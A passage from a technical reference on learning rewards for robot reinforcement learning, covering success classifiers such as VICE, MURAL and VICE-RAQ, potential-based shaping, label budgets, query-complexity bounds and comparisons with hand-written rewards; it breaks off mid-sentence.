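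The single update is an approximation that works only because the weights were meta-learned. When Li and colleagues took one update from weights without meta-learning, the results were much worse. They also had to give extra weight to data close to the state being scored. They measured closeness by straight-line distance, with a scale tuned for each task. Straight-line distance is reasonable for positions and joint angles, but it is a poor measure of how far apart the scenes in two camera images are.

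### How well did MURAL explore?

The tests covered seven simulated tasks. Two were mazes, and three used a Sawyer arm to push a puck, open a door and lift a ball. In the other two, a four-legged robot crossed a maze and a robotic hand repositioned an object. The learner had 150 success examples for each task, and every method had five runs.

MURAL learned faster than VICE and often finished with a higher success rate. Li and colleagues tuned VICE separately for each task, including whether to smooth its classifier with mixup. MURAL also beat methods that rewarded only novelty, and VICE with a novelty bonus. It generally matched or beat a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal, although an engineer who knew the task could probably write a better one.

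Li and colleagues tested whether MURAL is just a computationally intensive way to count visits. They trained the CNML classifier without success examples and added its score to an ordinary classifier's reward. This combination performed poorly, so the examples must help with exploration as well as define the goal.

These results are good evidence for including uncertainty in the reward, but they don't show that MURAL would work in the setting of the 2019 robot experiments. Its classifier received positions and angles, not images, and Li and colleagues didn't test the method on a real robot. They leave real-world use to future work.

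### When does shaping change the best policy?

Guidance that helps the learner early on can also change what it eventually learns. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) notes that adding an arbitrary bonus to a reward can change the best policy. A robot that earns a bonus whenever a mug is near the coaster may learn to keep the mug there rather than finish the task.

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its *potential*, and for every move from s to s′ add

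F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 10 near the coaster and 0 far from it, with γ = 0.99. Moving the mug towards the coaster earns 9.9. Moving it away again costs 10, which discounting by one step reduces to 9.9, so the round trip earns nothing. Over a whole trajectory of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way:

Σₜ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

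If the task goes on indefinitely and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes, leaving only the starting potential, which the learner can't influence. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a matching result for the maximum-entropy values that soft actor-critic uses, in which the values of all actions in a state s shift by the same Φ(s).

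The guarantee may not hold when attempts end, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and the learner could gain by finishing in a failing state with a high potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual solution of setting the potential to zero in every state where an attempt can end.

Fu, Luo and Levine explain that bonuses of this form are the only ones that are always safe when nothing is known about how actions change the state. Researchers have since extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, which matters for a classifier that keeps training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 extension that converts any bonus into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best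 policy, and proposed reducing the bonus to zero by the end of training instead.

None of this protects a learner whose only reward is a classifier's score. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding a bonus to the task's reward from replacing that reward, and says that a replacement has no guarantee unless someone proves a link to the original task. RAQ, VICE and MURAL all replace the reward, and mixup only changes the shape of the replacement. Researchers who say these methods provide "shaping" mean that the score rises on the way to success. This probably happened when VICE outperformed the true binary signal on two tasks.

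This kind of shaping can change which policy is best. In the earlier two-step example, adding up log-probabilities gave keeping the mug on the rim a higher score than pushing it to the middle. MURAL can also reward novelty more than success. In the formula above, a success state with 10 examples and 40 visits scores 11/52, or 0.21, while a failing state the robot has never visited scores 0.5.

MURAL's tendency to explore new states is sometimes useful. In a two-sided maze, Li and colleagues provided success examples only on the far left and placed extra rewards on the right, closer to the start. MURAL explored both sides and found the extra rewards, but VICE went left and never found them.

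A person could restore the guarantee by judging every attempt. Those judgements would be the task's reward, and the classifier's score could serve as the potential. A poor classifier might then slow the robot's learning, but it would not change which policy is best. This would take many more labels than the 25 to 75 queries in the 2019 robot experiments.

### Rewarding the path to success

Tsao and colleagues also start from a success signal for every attempt, but their bonus doesn't take the form of a potential. Their method, *success visitation matching*, compares where successful and failed attempts have been. Let w⁺(s, a) be the share of successful attempts that pass through state s with action a at a given step, and w⁻(s, a) the same share for failed attempts. The reward is

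r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ · clip( log[ w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a) ] )

Here r_out is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, λ sets the size of the bonus, and the clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β.

Suppose the robot has pushed the mug onto the coaster in 10 attempts and failed in 30. It moved its arm behind the mug in 8 of the successes and 3 of the failures, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and its logarithm is 2.08. Multiplying by λ = 0.05, a value used in the experiments, gives a bonus of 0.10. If the arm drifted to the edge of the table in 1 success and 15 failures, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the bonus is −0.08.

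A success classifier would score both of these states near zero because the mug isn't on the coaster in either. VICE and MURAL learn what the finished task looks like, and they guide the learner toward it only by how closely a state resembles the finished task or how novel the state is. Success visitation matching learns which states tend to come before success, even if they look nothing like the finished task.

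Real states are too varied to count, so the discriminator f from the previous section estimates the ratio w⁺/w⁻ instead. After f is trained on equal numbers of examples from successful and failed attempts, the estimate is f/(1 − f).

They prove that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if actions have predictable results and the shares come from exact counts. The proof depends on dead ends, states from which the learner can no longer succeed in the time left. No successful attempt has passed through a dead end, so the bonus there is at its minimum, −λβ. From any other state, the learner can get at least that much at every step and also earn 1 for finishing the task. Entering an avoidable dead end therefore lowers the total reward by at least 1, so the best policy never does it. This is consistent with the 1999 result, which concerns bonuses that are safe in any environment.

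The proof fails if luck affects the outcome. Suppose a risky push succeeds 50% of the time and a careful one 60%, but in five early attempts with each, the risky push succeeds four times and the careful one twice. The logarithms are 0.98 for the risky push and −0.81 for the careful one. If the two pushes differ over two steps and λ = 0.05, the risky push is worth 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.60 and the careful one 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52, so the learner prefers the worse push. More attempts would correct this, but the guarantee no longer applies. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and argue that their results on a real robot show the method can work when outcomes aren't perfectly predictable.

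### Does it help, and when does it start to help?

In simulation, Tsao and colleagues improved existing robot policies on 16 kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and three from the RoboCasa benchmark. They compared their reward, success visitation matching, with the success signal alone and with several other bonuses, including one for novelty and one that ranked whole attempts. On LIBERO, success visitation matching learned faster than the others and reached average success rates above 80%. On RoboCasa it reached about 90%, while none of the other methods improved the starting policy. With π₀, a large general-purpose robot model, it reached 90% in about half as many steps as the success signal alone.

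The experiments also included a real robot arm, trained to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, with a person supplying the success signal. The arm exceeded 80% success on all three tasks. With the success signal alone, it didn't improve on the corn cob or drawer tasks. Each success rate was measured over 20 attempts, so a measured rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. The contrast with no improvement is still convincing. The experiments don't include VICE or MURAL, so they can't show whether learning from the path works better than learning from success examples.

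They also don't guide the robot before its first success. Until then, w⁺ is zero everywhere, so every state gets the same minimum bonus and the reward is flat again. The starting policies on LIBERO already succeeded in 1% to 55% of attempts, depending on the task. At 1%, the 20 attempts that Tsao and colleagues collected before training would have only an 18% chance of including a success. In their tests without a starting policy, 200 demonstrations supplied the first successes. Of the methods here, only MURAL rewards exploration when the robot has just pictures of the finished task.

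## How many labels does it take?

Published methods use between five and 10,000 labels for a single task. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, needed only five because they had already trained their classifier on thousands of labels for other tasks. The table compares their label counts with those of VICE and VICE-RAQ. Its last column gives the share of the robot's own states that a person labelled during training.

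| Method | Task | Success examples | Later labels | Steps | Share of states labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICE | Ant (simulated) | 500 | 0 | millions | 0 |
| VICE | Maze (simulated) | 1,000 | 0 | millions | 0 |
| VICE | Pusher (simulated) | 10,000 | 0 | millions | 0 |
| VICE-RAQ | Mug (real) | 80 | 25 | 6,200 | 0.40% |
| VICE-RAQ | Cloth (real) | 80 | 50 | 25,000 | 0.20% |
| VICE-RAQ | Book (real) | 80 | 75 | 19,000 | 0.39% |
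| Few-shot | Arranging two objects (real) | 5 | 0 | none (planning) | 0 |
| Few-shot | Shaping a rope (simulated) | 5 | 0 | | 0 |
| Few-shot | Walking to an object (simulated) | 5 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues use "millions" to describe generally how much experience VICE needs, not as a count for each task. Later methods that learn from success examples alone fall between these extremes. MURAL uses 150 examples per task and RCE uses 200. Two of the 2026 systems don't fit the table because the number of labels they use grows as the robot trains. In EvoHIL a person confirms every success, and in the real-robot tests of success visitation matching a person judged every attempt.

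The share of states labelled is a poor measure of effort because it falls when the robot runs longer. The cloth task has the lowest share of the three real tasks but took twice as many answers as the mug. The total label budgets were 105 for the mug, 130 for the cloth and 155 for the book.

### How many examples does VICE need?

Singh and colleagues introduced queries partly because VICE needs so many success examples. They write in one passage that it sometimes needs several thousand, but in another that it usually uses around 50,000 when the learner sees images. Fu and colleagues used 500 to 10,000, with the 10,000 for a task with images. "Several thousand" fairly describes that range, but 50,000 is five times its upper end, and Singh and colleagues name no experiment that used so many.

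None of these figures is a measured minimum. Examples are easy to generate in a simulator, so Fu and colleagues had no reason to minimise the number they used. Later results suggest that VICE can work with far fewer. The off-policy version solved the simulated mug task from 10 examples and the real cloth task from 80. But those results came from different tasks and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so they don't show that 80 examples would have been enough for Pusher.

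It is therefore unclear whether queries cut the number of labels needed from thousands to about a hundred. The 2019 experiments support only the narrower claim that a robot starting from 80 examples did better with queries than without them on the mug task and probably on the book task. To find the minimum, someone would have to train the same robot on the same task with several different label counts. Eysenbach and colleagues did this for RCE in simulation, and the number of examples it needed ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the task. Singh and colleagues report only one label count for each real task.

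### Moving the labels to earlier tasks

A person who wants a fork to the right of a plate can usually show another person what they mean with a few photographs, because the viewer already knows that the relative position of the objects probably matters and that the position of the robot's arm probably doesn't. A classifier trained from scratch lacks this knowledge. If it were trained on five positive examples and no negative ones, it could reach zero loss by labeling every image a success.

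Xie and colleagues give the classifier this background by training it on many earlier tasks, each with labelled successes and failures. They use meta-learning, as MURAL does, but for a different purpose. Let θ be the classifier's starting weights. For each earlier task, training goes as follows.

1. Draw five successes and take one step of ordinary training on them, which gives the adapted weights θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). Here L is the cross-entropy loss on the five successes, ∇L is its gradient and α is the step size.
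2. Measure the loss of the adapted classifier on other images from the same task, both successes and failures.
3. Change θ to reduce that second loss.

Because the second loss includes failures, it favors starting weights that let the classifier learn to reject failures from five successes alone. For a new task, a person supplies five successes, the classifier takes the same training step on them, and its output becomes the reward. The classifier's probabilities were not always reliable, so Xie and colleagues set the reward to zero when the probability fell below a threshold they had chosen on a separate set of tasks.

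The earlier tasks needed a lot of labels. For object arrangement, the researchers placed pairs of objects in many positions and photographed them. They defined 122 tasks, such as "the first object is to the left of the second", with about 25 successes and 45 failures each. That comes to roughly 8,540 labels on 5,490 different photographs, since one photograph could be used for several tasks. The rope tasks used 11,800 images and the navigation tasks 10,200, but the simulator supplied those labels. In the navigation tasks, for example, an image counted as a success if the program had placed the viewer 70 to 90 units from the target object and roughly facing it.

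The few-shot method saves labels overall only if it is used on enough new tasks. It needs five examples per task, compared with 105 to 155 labels for VICE-RAQ, so it saves 100 to 150 labels each time. At that rate, it would take 57 to 85 new tasks to offset the 8,540 labels used for object arrangement. This comparison overstates the benefit of the few-shot method if the new tasks are unlike the old ones. Xie and colleagues expect little benefit when tasks share no visual structure, so photographs of objects side by side would probably not help a robot judge whether a cloth has wrinkles.

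The classifier learned useful goals from five examples. Xie and colleagues tested it on a real Sawyer arm with 20 arrangements of objects it had never seen, using a planner that predicts future camera images and searches for actions whose predicted result scores well. About half of the failures on single arrangements came from the planner, and they conclude that the planner could have completed at least 85% of the tasks with a good enough reward. These figures imply a success rate of roughly 70%. In navigation, the learner reached the right object in 77.8% of 45 trials, compared with 33% when the reward was pixel-by-pixel similarity to the example images and 44% when the reward compared compressed versions of the images.

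But five examples did not stop the learner from exploiting the classifier. On the rope tasks, the median distance from the goal shape was 0.27, compared with 0.54 for the pixel comparison and 0.16 for a reward based on the rope's true position. In most of the tasks that went badly, the learner did maximise the classifier's score, so the fault lay with the classifier. Xie and colleagues suggest retraining it on the states the learner reaches, as VICE does. Labels are needed both to convey what the person wants and to correct classifier errors that the learner later finds, and this method reduces only the number needed for the first purpose.

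### Asking where plausible rewards disagree

These experiments don't show how few queries could be enough in principle. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove an upper limit on the number of queries one algorithm needs, under strong assumptions. The algorithm learns about the world and about the goal separately.

1. The robot explores without any reward, favouring unfamiliar states, and stores what it sees.
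2. The algorithm chooses which stored states and actions to ask about.
3. The person answers "good" or "bad" to all of them in one batch.
4. The algorithm fits a model of the person's answers, and gives a reward of 1 where the model predicts "good" with a probability above one half and 0 elsewhere.
5. It uses the stored experience to plan a policy for that reward, with no further exploration.

To choose the queries in the second step, the algorithm looks for cases on which plausible models could still disagree. Let F be the set of models under consideration, and let z be a stored state and action. The score of z is

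b(z) = max | f(z) − f′(z) |

where the maximum runs over all pairs of models f and f′ in F that nearly agree on everything already chosen. The algorithm picks the z with the highest score, adds it to the list, recalculates the scores and repeats. The calculation doesn't use the person's answers, which is why the person can give them all in one sitting. By contrast, RAQ's person has to be available every few minutes throughout the run.

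The number of queries depends on how much a model can still vary once some of its values are known. The *eluder dimension* measures this. Suppose we list cases so that, for each new case, some pair of models in F nearly agrees on all the earlier cases but differs on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such list at a given precision.

Suppose there are 100 possible mug positions and the model stores a separate value for each. Knowing 99 of the values reveals nothing about the last one, so the dimension is 100. If the model's score is instead a fixed multiple of one measured quantity, its value at one point nearly determines its value everywhere, and the dimension is about 1. For a linear model with d features it is about d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kong and Yang use the larger of a rescaled eluder dimension and a second quantity, which measures how many models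 it takes to approximate every member of F. Calling this larger number dim, the total number of queries is at most of order

H · dim² / Δ²

Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, and Δ measures the reliability of the answers. If the person is right at least 80% of the time on every case, Δ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The factor H appears because the algorithm learns a separate reward for every step of the attempt. This factor would presumably be unnecessary for a condition that stays the same throughout, such as the mug being on the coaster. Without H, the formula gives 100/0.09, or about 1,100 queries, for a linear model with 10 features and a person who is right 80% of the time. The full bound also contains constants and logarithms, so this figure shows only how it scales.

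The bound doesn't depend on how good the final policy has to be, even though ordinary reinforcement learning needs more reward observations as the target gets stricter. This is because every reward here is exactly 0 or 1, and the person is always better than chance by at least Δ. After enough answers, the algorithm has classified every stored case correctly with high probability, and further answers can't improve on that. A stricter target still requires more exploration, which needs no labels.

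Kong and Yang also ran a small simulation with a finite number of states and a linear reward. Their algorithm needed about 70 queries to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 without this rule. In another test, getting within 0.01 took about 2,000 steps of experience and 150 queries, so the number of queries was 7.5% of the number of steps. This is a much higher share than in the 2019 robot runs, but the simulated person was right only slightly more than half the time (Δ = 0.05).

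### How this rule differs from RAQ's

RAQ queries the state with the highest predicted success, even if every plausible model makes the same prediction for that state. Suppose the arm is hiding the coaster and all the plausible models wrongly give this view a success probability near 0.98. RAQ would query the view, and the person's label would reveal the error. Kong and Yang's rule would give the view a low score and skip it. Skipping it is safe under their theory, which assumes that F contains the true model of the person's answers. The true model would then be among the plausible ones, so any prediction they all share would be correct.

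A neural network trained on 80 photographs gives no such assurance. Several networks can make the same mistake if none of them has seen a hidden coaster labelled as a failure. RAQ's rule is therefore safer when all the models may share a mistake, but the disagreement rule needs fewer labels if that can't happen.

Kong and Yang's disagreement rule is more likely than RAQ to query successes that look unusual. Suppose plausible models give scores between 0.1 and 0.6 to a mug standing on the coaster with its handle hidden. RAQ may never query this view if other states score higher, but the disagreement rule ranks it near the top because the models' scores differ so much. The rule also covers all the states from the exploration phase, so the stored experience can be reused for a second task with a new set of answers, whereas RAQ's answers concentrate on states that one policy tended to visit during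 one run.

### Labellers who make random mistakes

Random errors raise the bound on the number of queries, which is proportional to 1/Δ². This factor is 4.9 for a person who is right 95% of the time, 11 for 80% and 100 for 60%.

One remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. If a labeller is right 80% of the time and each error is independent of the others, the majority of three answers is right with probability

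0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. With five answers the figure is 94%. The improvement is real but expensive, since five answers buy only 14 percentage points.

Under Kong and Yang's bound, money is better spent on labeling new cases than on repeating questions about the same ones. Taking the majority of three votes per case raises Δ from 0.3 to 0.396, which reduces the number of different cases needed by a factor of 1.7. But each case takes three answers, so the total number of answers rises by about 70%. The fitted model already averages out errors across similar cases, and it does so more efficiently than repeated questions.

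VICE-RAQ can't rely on that averaging, because it has so few answers and gives each "yes" so much weight. A wrong "yes" puts a failure into the success set, while a wrong "no" only loses one possible success example, so it may make sense to check only the "yes" answers. Suppose 25 queries include 15 failures and 10 successes, and the labeller is right 80% of the time. The table shows the average result of four ways of asking.

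| Rule for accepting a success | Answers needed | Failures accepted | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 25 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| A second "yes" after the first | 36 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Majority of three | up to 75 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Majority of five | up to 125 | 0.9 | 9.4 |

Requiring a second "yes" results in the fewest failures being accepted as successes and adds only 11 questions, but it also rejects more than a third of the real successes. This is probably a good tradeoff for a method that is harmed more by false positives than by false negatives.

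All of these calculations assume independent errors. Repeating a question can't correct systematic errors. A person who misreads a photograph because the book seems to be on the shelf will probably misread it again, and then the second answer adds no information.

### One label per attempt

In Kong and Yang's setup, a person judges single states and actions. In some tasks it is easier to judge a whole attempt, for instance by checking at the end whether the robot has folded a pile of clothes. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner whose only feedback is one yes or no after each attempt.

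They assume that the answer follows a *logistic model*. A known function φ summarises the whole attempt τ as a list of d numbers, and an unknown list of weights w determines how much each number counts. The probability of a "yes" is

P(yes | τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · φ(τ)))

The probability is 0.5 when the weighted sum w · φ(τ) is 0, 0.88 when it is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2. In the simplest version, φ records the learner's state and action at each step, so the weights measure how much each choice of action helped or hurt.

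After each attempt, the algorithm estimates w from all the labels so far. It also estimates how actions change the state, and adds a bonus for attempts whose outcome is still uncertain. It then picks the policy that would do best if these optimistic estimates were true. If that policy fails, the label corrects the estimate.

Chatterji and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the best policy's chance of a "yes" and that of the policy used, summed over N attempts. They prove that regret grows in proportion to √N, ignoring logarithms. The average gap per attempt therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it from 10 percentage points to 1 takes 100 times as many labelled attempts.

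In Kong and Yang's result, by contrast, the number of labels doesn't depend on the target. Their learner only needs to find out which of two values each reward has, and the two values are a fixed margin apart. Chatterji and colleagues' learner tries to maximise the probability of a "yes", which can be anything between 0 and 1. Two policies can therefore be very close, and it takes many attempts to tell one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 81% of the time.

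The guarantee applies when the numbers of states and actions are finite. It doesn't ensure that a computer can find the optimistic policy in reasonable time, because the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far in the attempt. A second version of the algorithm is practical to compute, but it needs further assumptions about the features and the environment, and its regret grows faster with the number of attempts.

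The constants are also very large. One term in the bound is

√(κd) · (d³ + B^(3/2)) · √N

where B is an upper limit on the size of w, and κ grows roughly exponentially with B. With only 10 features and B = 2, κ can be as high as 9.5, and the term is about 9,800√N. Regret can never exceed N, because the gap on each attempt is at most 1. The bound therefore gives no information until the learner has made about 96 million attempts. The proof establishes that learning from one label per attempt is possible and how it improves with more labels, but it can't help anyone to choose a budget.

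### Dividing an attempt into segments

A person could judge parts of an attempt if one label per attempt is too few and one per step is too many. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides an attempt of H steps into m equal segments, and the person answers yes or no at the end of each. In the paper's model, every step has a hidden reward between −r_max and r_max, and the probability of a "yes" is the logistic function of the segment's total reward.

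Long segments cause a problem in this model because the logistic function flattens out. For totals of 0 and 1, the chances of a "yes" are 50% and 73%, so a few dozen labels reveal the difference. For totals of 9 and 10 they are 99.988% and 99.995%, and the person says "yes" almost every time in both cases. Du and colleagues prove that the regret of their algorithm contains the factor

exp( H · r_max / (2m) )

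and that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size on the hardest problems. More segments mean smaller totals, so the factor shrinks quickly as m grows.

More segments also mean more labels per attempt. Rearranging the lower limit on regret shows that the minimum total number of labels that could achieve a given average regret is proportional to m² · exp(H · r_max / m), where m is the number of segments. This is lowest when m is half of H · r_max. The table uses the values from Du and colleagues' experiments, H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, so the best number of segments is 25.

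| Segments per attempt | Factor in the regret | Fewest labels, relative to 25 segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 billion | about 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 148 | 119 |
| 10 | 12 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

On these figures, judging every step would take 3.6 times as many labels as judging every fourth step, for the same result. Judging whole attempts would be impractical. The simulated experiments, with nine states, five actions and 30,000 attempts, followed the same pattern, and regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased.

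The result depends on the answers being yes or no. If the person instead gives a noisy numerical estimate of each segment's total reward, how many segments there are makes almost no difference. Shorter segments give more observations, but each covers less of the attempt, and the two effects cancel out. A yes-or-no answer almost completely hides the difference between totals of 9 and 10, which a numerical estimate still shows.

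One label per attempt can still work for the mug. Whether it ends up on the coaster depends only on the last image, so a longer attempt doesn't make the answer less informative. The model better fits a person who gives a thumbs up or down to a stretch of driving, where many small merits and faults add up. But the mug labels carry little information when nearly all of them are the same. A yes-or-no answer conveys a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If the robot succeeds in 1% of its attempts, an answer conveys 0.08 bits on average, and 25 answers about randomly chosen attempts convey two bits in total. RAQ's query rule helps by making a "yes" more likely.

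### Do the bounds apply to neural networks?

None of these bounds is useful for the classifiers in the robot experiments, which were neural networks that took images as input. Kong and Yang's examples of models with a bounded eluder dimension are linear models, simple extensions of them, and polynomials of limited degree. Even a linear model that used the 21,168 numbers in the raw mug image as features would have a dim² of about 448 million, while the real run used 25 queries.

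An upper bound gives a number of queries that is always enough. The actual need may be far lower, so the bound is consistent with 25 queries working, but the theory can't explain why they did. A network might reduce the image to a few useful features, such as the mug's distance from the coaster, and a linear model on those features would have a small dimension. But the theory assumes the features are known in advance, and the 2019 network had to learn them during the same run.

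The exploration phase is a further obstacle. For a finite environment, the number of exploratory attempts in Kong and Yang's theorem is of order

H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted gap from the best policy. With 10 steps, 100 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, this comes to 800 million attempts, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The simulation managed with a few thousand steps, so the bound is very loose. Still, the algorithm saves labels by exploring broadly before it knows the goal, and on a real robot an hour of exploration may cost more than a few dozen answers. VICE-RAQ's robot explored only what its current reward made attractive, and learned to push the mug in 90 minutes.

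The disagreement rule is easier to apply to deep networks than the bounds are. Nobody can search through every network that fits the data, but Reddy and colleagues chose some of their queries by training several networks and comparing their predictions. Singh and colleagues thought that around 50 queries per run was still a significant burden, and suggested that a classifier that estimates its uncertainty better might need fewer. Kong and Yang leave testing their rule with deep networks to future work.

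## How does a learned reward compare with one written by hand?

A success classifier needs about a hundred labels and has to keep training while the robot learns. A written reward needs neither, so whether a learned reward is worthwhile depends on how hard the written reward would be to produce and how well it would work. Researchers have seldom compared the two directly, and most of the comparisons come from groups that were developing learned rewards.

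### Comparisons in simulation

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with an engineered reward on Pusher, the simulated pushing task. The engineered reward was

r = −0.2 · ‖x_block − x_arm‖ − ‖x_block − x_goal‖

where the bars denote the distance between two positions. Suppose the arm is 0.3 m from the block and the block is 0.5 m from the goal. The reward is then −0.56. It rises to −0.50 when the arm reaches the block, and to −0.25 when the arm has pushed the block halfway to the goal. The first term guides the arm before it has touched anything, which a sparse reward can't do.

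VICE performed about as well as this formula, which is a good result for a reward nobody had to design. But both methods relied on the simulator. The formula needs the block's position at every step, which a real robot with only a camera doesn't have, and VICE needed its 10,000 simulated success states.

A later comparison was less favourable to VICE. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated three-fingered hand to move an object to a target position and angle. Their written reward was

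r = −2 log(position error) − log(angle error)

Halving the position error adds 1.39 to this reward, whether the error falls from 10 cm to 5 cm or from 1 cm to 0.5 cm, so the reward still gives strong guidance near the goal. The researchers counted the steps each reward needed before the average error during training fell below a threshold. An object 2 cm out of place and turned 13° too far would be almost exactly at that threshold.

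| Input to the learner | Scene reset after each attempt | Written reward | VICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and angles | Yes | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions and angles | No | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Images | Yes | 800,000 | Not reached |
| Images | No | Not reached | Not reached |

With positions and angles as input, VICE needed two to three and a half times as much experience as the written reward to reach the threshold. With images, only the written reward reached it. The test favors the written reward, which is built from the same two errors as the threshold. The counts are approximate averages over three seeds. VICE had only 200 success images, so a shortage of examples may explain part of the difference from the Pusher results.

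MURAL did well against a hand-written reward, but that reward was straight-line distance, which is misleading in a maze. The simulations suggest that a learned reward can match a simple formula, but that a robot learns faster from a good formula with exact measurements.

### The cloth-draping baseline

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on a real robot, in their cloth-draping task. The handwritten reward was based on the straight-line distance from the gripper to a target position. Under this reward, the arm moved the gripper straight to the right place but left the cloth undraped, because no straight path can drape it. VICE-RAQ, which uses a learned reward, learned the task.

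"End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering" presents the failure of its hand-written reward as evidence that complex real-world tasks require a reward learned from pixels, but the baseline was too weak to support that claim. Its reward ignored the cloth, and, unlike VICE-RAQ, its policy received the gripper's position instead of camera images. A policy that can't observe the cloth might fail under any reward.

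Nobody tried a strong engineered reward on this task. An engineer could have rewarded the gripper for passing through a few waypoints on a curved path, which needs no new sensors. With a depth camera, the engineer could have rewarded how closely the cloth followed the box's surface. Either reward might have failed too, but the experiment shows only that a reward with no information about the cloth was not enough.

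### What can each kind of reward express?

In principle, the two kinds of reward are equally expressive. Fu and colleagues point out that any reward that never exceeds zero can be treated as the log-probability of an event. The Pusher reward of −0.56, for example, corresponds to an event with probability 0.57. In practice, a handwritten reward combines quantities that someone has arranged to measure, while a classifier can use anything visible in the image.

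A learned reward helps most when success is easy to recognise and hard to define. A person can see at once that a cloth has wrinkles, but a hand-written reward would have to measure the cloth's shape and include a rule for how much unevenness to allow.

Having several acceptable outcomes is a weaker reason to learn the reward. In the bookshelf task, a hand-written reward could also accept either empty slot by using the book's distance to the nearer one, if the program has the book's position.

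Hand-written rewards are better when success depends on an exact tolerance. If an image 84 pixels wide covers 84 cm of table, each pixel spans 1 cm, so a mug 2.9 cm from its goal and one 3.1 cm away differ by only a fifth of a pixel. A position sensor could easily tell them apart, but neither a classifier nor a person could do so reliably from the image.

### The case for writing the reward

An engineer can read the Pusher formula, try it on a few arrangements of arm and block, and check that better arrangements score higher. If the target moves, the engineer changes one set of coordinates. A success classifier would need new examples, and Zhu and colleagues report that collecting their 200 images took just under an hour for each real task. A written reward also doesn't require anyone to answer questions during training.

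When success can be measured, a rule written by hand can also be exact. Researchers who study learned rewards use such rules to judge their own results. Zhu and colleagues, for example, required a real valve to be within 15° of its target angle.

But an exact measurement of the wrong quantity still gives a bad reward. The vacuum cleaner from the start of this reference earns a point for each unit of dirt it picks up. In a room with 20 units of dirt, cleaning once earns 20 points. If the robot then dumps the dirt and picks it up again nine times, it earns 200 in total. The sensor counts correctly throughout, but the robot exploits the rule that turns the count into a reward.

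A hand-written reward is easy to fix once someone notices the problem. If the robot loses a point for each unit of dirt it drops, it gains nothing by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again. A classifier has no line of code to correct, so fixing it takes new training data. Being able to read the reward helps less with preventing the problem, since the engineer still has to imagine a robot that dumps its own dirt.

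### The engineering that remains

Learning the reward removes one piece of engineering and leaves several others in place:

- **Camera placement.** The camera has to show whatever distinguishes success from failure, and the success photographs have to resemble what it will record during training, including the lighting, as the EvoHIL experiments showed.
- **Resets.** Someone or something has to return the mug to a starting position after each attempt. In the 2019 robot experiments, people did this by hand.
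- **Episode length.** A log-probability reward is never positive, so the robot may gain by ending an attempt early. Ten steps at p = 0.01 cost 46.1, but knocking the mug off the table after two steps costs only 9.2 if the attempt ends there with no penalty. The Pusher formula has the same problem.
- **Regularisation.** Singh and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100 classifier updates per 1,000 steps in simulation, and tested training with and without mixup. Trying all six combinations on the real robot would take 9 hours for the mug and 24 for the cloth.
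- **Thresholds.** Some systems turn the classifier's score into a sparse reward and need a cut-off, such as the 0.85 used in PAKT. VICE-RAQ has no cut-off, but someone has to choose how often it asks a question.

Tuning these settings also requires knowing which setting worked best. In simulation, the written success condition measures this. On a real robot, a person has to watch the trained policy and count its successes, which adds judgements that the label budget doesn't include.

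The researchers also simplified the tasks. In the simulated mug task, the arm could move only in a horizontal plane, and in the door task it had a hook instead of a gripper. These choices probably made it much easier for the robot to find a way to succeed, whatever reward it used.

### What it took to remove resets

Zhu and colleagues tried to remove the resets so that a robot could train unattended. They started with soft actor-critic, VICE and camera images, and simply stopped resetting the scene. The simulated hand made no progress at repositioning the object.

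Replacing the images with positions and angles reduced the error during training, but the trained policy still did badly from new starting positions. Once the object reaches the goal, the best action is to leave it there, so the hand spent most of its time near the goal and got little practice at reaching it from elsewhere. Resets had provided that practice and exposed the learner to the starting positions it would have to handle.

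The researchers' system, called R3L, adds two components:

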